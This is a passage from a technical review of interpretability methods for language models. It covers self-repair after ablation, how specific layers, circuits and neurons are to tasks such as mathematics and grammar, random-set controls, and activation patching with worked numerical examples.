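Removing a layer changes the logit by about −d + c, where d is the layer's direct effect and c is the summed change in the later layers' direct effects. If later layers depend on the removed output without compensating for its loss, c should be zero or negative, and the logit should fall by at least d. McGrath and colleagues found that c was positive for most prompts and layers. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If one of these layers had added 2 logits to the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

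In McGrath and colleagues' example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was ablated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads. Compensation also came from some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token but lowered it less when there was less to counteract. The direct effect of the removed attention predicted the size of the compensation especially well at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the damage it repaired. Removing early layers caused large total damage but had almost no direct effect, because their contribution passes through all the later layers.

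Removing an entire attention layer is drastic, and recalling facts is a narrow task, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and ran the models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

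Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers, but it was incomplete and very irregular. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction. On average, ablating a head still did some damage even when self-repair occurred. Rushing and Nanda find this partly reassuring, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and an important head will often stand out even if the damage understates its contribution. Researchers are more likely to misclassify heads of middling importance.

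Part of the repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges whatever is left, as it can when a whole block is missing. With S and S′ for the stream's length before and after the removal, ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, and assuming that later components stay the same, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

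Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.3 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.306, so the ablation appears to do almost nothing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. This compensation is a by-product of the arithmetic, and there's no reason to think training selected for it.

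Other repair comes from individual neurons in later MLP blocks. These neurons lower the correct token's score when the head is present and do so less when it is absent. In Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final block often made up for at least 10% of the removed head's contribution. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so a researcher couldn't prevent the repair by switching off a fixed set of neurons before testing a head.

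Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in GPT-2 small, while studying the indirect-object task. Some heads, which they called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. They called these backup heads and suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also showed self-repair although it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

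The backup heads may also do more than replace removed heads, since Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in ordinary text with nothing removed. They suggest that an early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to copy the name does so and writes a signal that keeps later heads from copying it too. Without that first head, the original signal would still be there for the later heads to act on. When they gave the backup heads the version of the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names. The account doesn't seem to apply to every head, because induction heads appear to have no such backups, though this observation is anecdotal.

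### Removing several parts at once

If the remaining parts compensate for one missing block, removing those parts too should do more damage than the sum of the separate losses. The MambaVision experiments tested this in 2026. In the smallest model, the losses from removing each of the six attention blocks separately add up to 3.0 percentage points. Removing all six together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about 7 times as much. Removing all six Mamba blocks together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of their separate losses. Across the three model sizes, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

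Several disturbances together might do extra damage regardless of their content, so Kousar and Zia repeated the group removals with shuffled disturbances. They applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the network, so disturbances that pointed in similar directions still did. Together, the shuffled disturbances did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Most of the extra damage therefore depends on what the blocks compute. When the same blocks were removed one at a time, the content of the disturbance made hardly any difference, which suggests that each block's content is partly available from other blocks of its type.

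This supports removing whole groups to expose redundancy, but the evidence has limits. In pairs of neighbouring blocks, shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the extra damage, so finding that removing a pair does more harm than expected isn't good evidence of shared content. Within each stage of MambaVision, attention blocks always come after Mamba blocks, so the difference between 20.6 and 3.9 points could be due to depth. The experiment also doesn't show whether the surviving blocks changed their behaviour, as in self-repair, or already carried the same information.

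### Layers whose removal harms mathematics

The strongest apparent evidence that removing one layer can isolate an ability comes from *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025). Nepal and colleagues zeroed each layer in turn in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three further-trained variants of each. They tested the models on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500 (harder mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions). Removing layer 23 of the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 of the Llama models, typically cut maths accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from removing any one layer was 10–30%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers.

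Some evidence supports this. The same layers stood out in nearly all the variants and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500, and Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23. If mathematics were simply fragile, removing almost any layer should hurt it badly, but most removals did far less harm than removing these layers.

But the tasks differ in how many steps must be correct. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. Over k steps its accuracy is pᵏ. If an ablation lowers p from 0.98 to 0.80, accuracy on a one-step question falls from 98% to 80%. On an eight-step problem it falls from 85% to 17%, a relative drop of 80%. The damage to each step is the same in both cases, yet the results resemble those for trivia and mathematics. The same multiplication would also make a layer only modestly more important than its neighbours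 look critical.

Differences in prompts and scoring may have widened the gap between mathematics and trivia. The mathematics prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the Qwen models' trivia prompt generally asked for a direct, concise answer. Two of the Llama variants also received a step-by-step prompt for trivia, but recalling a fact rarely needs several steps that build on one another. A trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

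Evidence from other studies is mixed. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions that don't require the model to write out an answer. Removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 6 to 8 points, and the largest drops came from early layers, not from layers 15 and 18. If the intact model was not far above guessing, a floor effect could partly explain the small drops. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes models that fell into repetitive loops after losing one or two layers, sometimes after finding a promising step. This failure to sustain a long answer would lower mathematics scores even if the models lost no mathematical skill.

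Long answers can't be the whole explanation, because *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing layers near the middle still caused substantial drops on elementary arithmetic when the model wasn't asked to write out a solution. The sample errors that Nepal and colleagues print also suggest a problem with calculation. One question asks how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Qwen without layer 23 correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 gave 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Both models chose a sound method but made an arithmetic mistake. A few samples can't establish a pattern, but if it holds, these layers support something narrower than mathematical reasoning.

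Borobia and colleagues switched off attention or Mamba-2 in the early, middle or late third of Falcon-H1-0.5B, which allows another comparison of fragility with specificity. The table gives the share of accuracy lost on GSM8K, and on MMLU after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing.

| Part removed | GSM8K accuracy lost | MMLU accuracy above chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mamba-2 | 95% | 98% |
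| Early attention | 90% | 91% |
| Middle Mamba-2 | 30% | 36% |
| Middle attention | 100% | 40% |
| Late Mamba-2 | 60% | 9% |
| Late attention | 35% | 5% |

Both late removals hurt mathematics while barely affecting MMLU, as expected if the harder task breaks first. That explanation fits the middle third less well. Removing attention there did similar damage to MMLU as removing Mamba-2, but the model solved none of 50 mathematics problems without attention and 14 without Mamba-2. Middle attention therefore seems to do something that matters for GSM8K but mostly not for MMLU. That could be calculation, or looking back at the numbers in the problem while writing a long answer.

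The mathematics result probably has more than one cause. The affected layers seem to matter more than their neighbours for arithmetic or multi-step work, but much of the contrast with trivia could arise because long solutions are more fragile. Severe drops at specific layers aren't confined to mathematics. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also found them on a code-writing test, although performance on summarising news articles held up at most layers. If removing a layer harmed trivia far more than mathematics, difficulty would be a much less plausible explanation for that effect, but Nepal and colleagues report no such layer.

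## Experiments that remove one task's components and test other tasks

If removing a layer hurts mathematics more than trivia, the reason may be that mathematics breaks more easily. A better design is to find the components that matter for each of several tasks, remove each set in turn, and run every task after each removal. If a set mainly serves one task, removing it should hurt that task more than removing the other tasks' sets does. Because this compares different removals on the same task, differences in fragility between tasks matter much less.

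Earlier work on several tasks mostly compared circuits rather than the damage from removing them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for the indirect-object task and a coloured-objects task shared 78% of their attention heads. Other researchers found similar sharing among tasks that continue sequences and among tasks that edit strings of text. They took the shared components as evidence that the tasks use a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the model might equally need those components for every task, related or not, and designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

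### Six tasks under one another's ablations

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. They built each task's circuit in four steps:

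1. Pair each of 1,000 prompts with a corrupted version that has a different right answer.
2. Estimate from gradients how much each attention head and MLP block contributes to the right answer. They used two methods for this, EAP-IG and RelP.
3. Keep the top 10% of components for each prompt.
4. Put a component in the task's circuit if it is in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They repeated the whole procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

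The specificity gap is the drop in a task's score when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. Suppose the addition score drops 60 points without the addition circuit, and 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points without each of five other tasks' circuits. Those five drops average 58 points, so the gap is only 2 points, even though the addition circuit is clearly important for addition.

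The table gives averages over all tasks and models. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a matched random set, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Parts and scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
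| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks pass the necessity test easily, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

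These circuits are very coarse. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected 24 components as the top 10%, and an average of 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must overlap heavily, and removing either one removes most or nearly all of the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average circuit for a single prompt contained between 17 and all 28 of the MLP blocks. The near-zero gap is therefore good evidence against inferring a function from removing many whole blocks, but weak evidence about attention heads.

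The large number of MLP blocks in some circuits also makes it hard to build a matched control, which has to come from outside the circuit. If a circuit contains 24 of 26 MLP blocks, only two are left for the control, so it can't fully match the circuit. A control with fewer MLP blocks would probably do less damage and make the circuit look more necessary than it is. This may help explain why necessity is 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits and only 0.11 for the RelP circuits, which contain fewer MLP blocks. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares one circuit with another.

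### What unrelated circuits have in common

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Changing the scoring method therefore changed a circuit more than changing the task did, which is a reason for caution about any list of components from a single method.

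In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. From the last position of the prompt, one of these heads sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. This pattern, called an attention sink, occurs whatever the text is about. Another head sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and tended to attend to the words that mattered. It put 34% on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% on the names in indirect-object sentences. The third head attended more than most heads to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

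These heads seem to do general work, although the evidence is attention patterns from 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks might store knowledge or convert tokens into a more useful form, but they leave that analysis to future work, so most of this model's shared core is still unexplained.

They also split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to one task, using only components that appeared in the top 10% for every prompt. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition, which was also the only task whose exclusive components were fairly specific to it.

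The kind of components in the addition circuit may partly explain this exception. In both Llama models, that circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks, while the other tasks' circuits averaged 17 to 22. The part exclusive to addition could therefore include whole MLP blocks that the other circuits lacked. Losing whole blocks might explain why addition suffered so much, but not why the other tasks kept three quarters of their accuracy. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was again specific in most models. In the two Gemma models, that circuit consisted of about two MLP blocks, mostly in the last few layers. A whole block may therefore sometimes have a fairly narrow role, and addition is the most likely example among these six tasks.

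### Neurons are specific but rarely recur

Judging by the gap of nearly 30 points, neuron circuits are much more specific, but they include only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt. Li and Subramani measured reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Median reuse for heads and blocks was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% for one prompt is about 22,900 neurons, so 3.9% reuse is about 900 neurons. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear for 85% of prompts instead of half, reuse fell to practically zero.

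The indirect-object task suggests why. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani studied the task in Gemma 2 2B, using learned features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Neurons may well behave the same way, with some helping to produce "Mary" and others "John". Averaging over many prompts would then discard the neurons that determine the answer.

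The neuron circuits may look specific only because they are small. In Gemma 2 2B, they averaged 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, while the circuits of heads and blocks covered about 10% of the components. Size does affect the gap, which fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP when Li and Subramani started from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

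But circuit size can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard ARC questions had only about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 2,600. Removing those 170 neurons reduced accuracy on the hard ARC questions by more than half, while removing another task's circuit typically reduced it by less than a third.

Neurons can also be specific to a test without being specific to the ability the test is named after. Li and Subramani made the corrupted ARC prompts by reordering the answer options, so the scientific content was the same in both versions. Their scoring method relies on differences in activation between the two prompts, so it is more likely to pick out neurons that help to choose between A, B, C and D than neurons that hold scientific facts. The 170 neurons could therefore be specific to ARC without holding any scientific facts.

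### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on neurons, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers tested 46 tasks in four domains, which they took from research on specialised networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's estimated contribution over all the prompts and selected the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

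They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model performed a different task. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, and counted as correct only if the model ranked the right answer higher in both, so guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they belonged to different domains.

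| Domain of the removed neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. General damage is a poor explanation for the results in the other domains. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models without the physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

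Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, so some of the separation could come from the words rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the separation in the larger models. GPT-2 probably represents the meaning of the prompts less well than those models do, so this control is helpful but not decisive.

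The effects here are specific to a domain rather than a task. Han and colleagues never tested a task after ablating its own neurons, so they have no counterpart to the first term of the specificity gap. When they removed the neurons for one formal task, the other formal tasks lost 32% of their accuracy on average, which is evidence that tasks share neurons. Calling such a set "the addition neurons" because its removal spared grammar would therefore describe its role too narrowly.

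The two neuron experiments also differ in several other ways.

| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6 | 46, in four domains |
| Models | 5, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters | 6, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Neurons removed | Those in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts | The top 0.1% by total contribution |
| Main replacement value | Zero | The neuron's value on the other version of the problem |
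| Comparison | A task's own neurons with other tasks' neurons | Neurons from the same domain with neurons from other domains |

The replacement value that Han and colleagues used carries information about a different answer, so it can push the model towards a mistake. This report therefore classes their method as activation patching rather than ablation. They repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using zeros and averages as replacement values. Performance dropped less, but in every domain, removing that domain's own neurons still did more damage than removing another domain's.

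Both studies found that small sets of neurons matter much more to some tasks than to others, and that related tasks share more neurons. Among Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, only those for the two halves of ARC overlapped substantially. But removing neurons harmed unrelated tasks more in their experiments. In Gemma 2 2B, addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed, compared with the 2.5% that Han and colleagues report across domains. Both studies removed roughly two thousand neurons at a time, but this is a much larger share of a small model. Larger models may also have more room for separate mechanisms, as Li and Subramani suggest. Neither study separates the effect of model size from the effects of the share of neurons removed and the value used to replace them.

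Han and colleagues did vary the share of neurons within Qwen2.5-32B:

| Share of neurons removed | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the set grows, the ratio falls steeply, so a larger share of the damage lands on unrelated tasks, but the difference between the two losses rises. The specificity gap measures only this difference, so a researcher who reported it alone could conclude that the largest set was the most specific, even though removing it lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. Damage to other tasks is worth reporting separately because it matters more than the difference in judging whether an ablation isolates a behaviour.

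This work is consistent with the finding that whole blocks are unspecific. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with little overlap between the sets. If so, removing one of those layers would remove neurons for every domain at once, even if the individual neurons are quite specialised.

### Beating random parts is a weaker test

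Many studies compare the effect of removing a set of components only with the effect of removing random sets of the same size. Most random sets contain few important components, so removing any set that the model relies on heavily is likely to do more damage on almost any task. A larger effect than the random control therefore supports the claim that the set is necessary for the tested task, but doesn't show that it is unnecessary for other tasks.

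Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gives a clear example. Xu chose small sets of heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured four tasks in three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for any one token. Besides the indirect-object task, the models had to:

- complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (greater-than),
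- give the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week (successor), and
- say where a person lives after reading where two people live (variable binding).

One set consisted of heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The table shows how removing these heads changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | −82 | +26 |
| Greater-than | 0 | −6 |
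| Successor | −28 | −58 |
| Variable binding | −6 | −38 |

In OLMoE, removing eight such heads hurt three of the four tasks. On variable binding, removing random heads from the same layers as the task's own candidate heads lowered the score by only about 6 points. A researcher who tested only that task might have reported a circuit for variable binding, even though the eight heads mattered more for continuing sequences. Xu suggests that models like OLMoE, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks, build several abilities on top of previous-token attention. The study included only one such model, so this remains a hypothesis.

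Xu drew ten random sets for most comparisons, and their results show how unreliable a single draw can be. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of those results. The last column, calculated here from those figures, is the extra damage from removing the chosen heads, measured in standard deviations of the random results.

| Model and task | Chosen heads attend to | Change, chosen heads | Change, random heads | Extra damage |
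|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, indirect object | The repeated name | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 3.9 |
| OLMoE, indirect object | The right name | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, indirect object | The repeated name | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, successor | The current token | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Pythia, successor | The current token | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 0.6 |

Xu describes the OLMoE result as 34 times the random effect. That ratio divides by a mean close to zero and would change greatly with another ten draws, so the distance in standard deviations is more informative. On the successor task in OLMo, all five chosen heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great harm, so the 81-point drop there is weaker evidence than the 18-point drop in OLMoE.

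In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026, not the Wang of the indirect-object study) applied a random control to a larger set of heads. Wang used only the weights to calculate how strongly each head's output lines up with what each later head reads, then grouped GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five strongly connected communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads.

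To measure induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and calculated how much lower the loss was on the copy. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this benefit. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

The rest of the community therefore contributes something the induction heads can't fully replace, but this doesn't show that the community is specific to induction. The 30 heads also include two of the three name-mover heads from the indirect-object task, so removing all 30 might well damage that task too. Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known in advance, so the effect can't be compared with that of ablating the other four.

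A much smaller ablation in the same study shows that removing a narrow target can also damage other behaviour. Wang deleted two directions from GPT-2 small's residual stream, which removed 92.3% of the benefit from repetition, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. It also raised the average loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which multiplies perplexity by about 5. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 2 of 4,096 dimensions removed 89.5% of the benefit but raised the loss by 8.6, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. After that deletion the model can hardly predict text at all, so its failure to continue a repeated sequence is weak evidence about induction in particular.

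In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates, across all layers, whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

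Zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of coordinates. The selected coordinates also did more damage than random ones under mean ablation. The drop from zeroing varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but averaged 3.9 in the other five, including only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The evidence that the selected coordinates play a causal role is strong in two models and modest or weak in the rest.

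The selected sets for one kind of agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their coordinates with the sets for other kinds, but only 6% to 8% with those for phenomena unrelated to agreement. In Gemma, one coordinate appeared in the sets for 52 of the 67 phenomena. A random 1% would usually miss such a coordinate, so ablating a set that contains it could have a larger effect than the random control on many phenomena, even if the set isn't specific to any of them. The overlap suggests which phenomena would be impaired together, but testing this requires ablating one phenomenon's set and measuring performance on the others.

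When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected coordinates separately from two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon. This does not contradict the low reuse of neurons that Li and Subramani found, because the two studies measured different things. Two sets chosen from averages over 500 sentence pairs can overlap heavily even if neither contains much of what the model uses on a single sentence. Reproducibility across large samples is therefore a weaker result than finding that the model uses the same parts on each prompt.

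### Small head sets that damage some tasks and spare others

Removing a small set of heads can sometimes affect one task much more than another. Xu developed the method of choosing heads by attention pattern in earlier work on induction and previous-token heads, and some new results with it show this selectivity. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task from 90% to about 8% and left accuracy on greater-than unchanged. Removing five other heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the first year, lowered greater-than accuracy by 69 points. Removing any of ten random sets from the same layers had no effect on greater-than accuracy, and removing Pythia's induction heads changed it by less than one point.

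General damage can't easily explain this pattern, since a model that had lost most of its abilities would fail at greater-than too. The evidence is more complete for the previous-token heads, which Xu removed on all four tasks, than for the five greater-than heads. Those five clearly matter for greater-than, but calling them specific to it would require showing that the model can still do the indirect-object task and others without them. Even the previous-token heads were not exclusive to one task, since removing them also lowered performance on the successor task by 28 points.

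The selectivity didn't carry over to other models. On the indirect-object task, removing previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia. The most damaging set in OLMo was the heads that attend to the repeated name, and in OLMoE it was the heads that attend to the right name. Removing the previous-token heads improved performance on the task in both OLMo and OLMoE. Finding that a set of heads is selective in one model is therefore weak evidence about which heads matter in another.

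Xu's figures for the indirect-object task also call for caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% with very similar sentences. Some difference in prompts or scoring must explain the gap, and it might also affect the figures for the other models.

Heads can also have the expected attention pattern and still lower accuracy on the task. For variable binding in Pythia, Xu chose five heads that attend to the two cities in the text. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, which Xu thinks interfered with the answer. Xu then excluded all heads that attend mainly to the first token and chose from the rest. Removing these new heads lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same rule failed in OLMo, where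 the excluded heads seemed to do much of the computation the task needs.

A task can also be damaged without losing much accuracy. Removing the five candidate heads for greater-than in OLMo lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the average difference between the logits of later and earlier years fell from 5.0 to 3.0. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy on the indirect-object task almost unchanged, while the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. If a researcher had used either task to test whether removing another task's components was specific, and had measured only accuracy, they would have counted the task as undamaged.

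## Activation patching and what it can isolate

Removing a component takes away everything it writes, including information unrelated to the behaviour under test. Activation patching changes less because it replaces the component's output with its normal output on a different prompt. The researcher records the component's activation on one prompt, then inserts it while running the model on a second prompt that differs in one relevant detail.

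### The procedure and the score

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". With the Colosseum prompt as the clean one and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value saved in step 1. Everything after that component runs as usual.
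4. Measure the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.2 after the patch. The score is (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6, so the patch restored 60% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside this range, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If the patched logit difference were 5, the score would be 1.14, and if it were −4, −0.14.

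General damage can produce a misleading score here too. If a patch breaks the model so badly that "Rome" and "Paris" become equally likely, the logit difference rises from −3 to 0 and the score is 3/7, or 0.43, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and advise checking the two answers separately. "Rome" should become more likely if the patch restored the fact, whereas breaking the model mainly makes "Paris" less likely.

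### The second prompt fixes the question

The made-up block from the earlier example shows why patching can isolate more than removal does. The block writes an offset o, grammatical number s and topic t. Later layers turn these into preferences for plural verbs (A), cooking words (B) and something every text needs (C). The original sentence has a plural subject and is about cooking.

| Source of the block's output | (o, s, t) | A | B | C |
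|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | (3, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A sentence about cooking with a singular subject | (3, −1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| A sentence about sport with a plural subject | (3, 1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Zero ablation took all three preferences to 0, and mean ablation over balanced inputs took A and B to 0. The patch in the second row changes only A, because the block writes the same values for the offset and topic, which the two sentences share. The patch also reverses A, because later layers receive the information that the subject is singular. A therefore changes by 4, twice as much as under ablation.

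The third row uses a different second sentence and changes only B. The block is the same in both patches, so neither patch shows that the block is specific to number or to topic. Each patch isolates a piece of information that the block carries, which the researcher selects by choosing the second sentence.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the Colosseum:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What the patch can locate |
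|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | Where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where it represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Where it determines which fact about the landmark to recall |

An ablation that stops the model from saying "Rome" could have affected how it processes the language, the type of question or the landmark. A patch from the Louvre prompt keeps the language and the type of question the same, so if it changes "Rome" to "Paris", the component must carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

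Wang and colleagues used this method in GPT-2 small to study attention heads that detect when a name such as "John" has occurred before. These heads could pass on either the name or the position where it first occurred. Removing them would have shown that they matter, but not which signal they pass on. When the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the position signal was different, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads that use the signal. When they used outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, it dropped less than 8% as much. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position.

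### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching can go in either direction. Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. The two can give opposite answers for the same part of a model. Take two parts that feed into one behaviour, and patch one of them:

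| Patch to one part | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value into the corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays absent |
| Corrupted value into the clean run | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |

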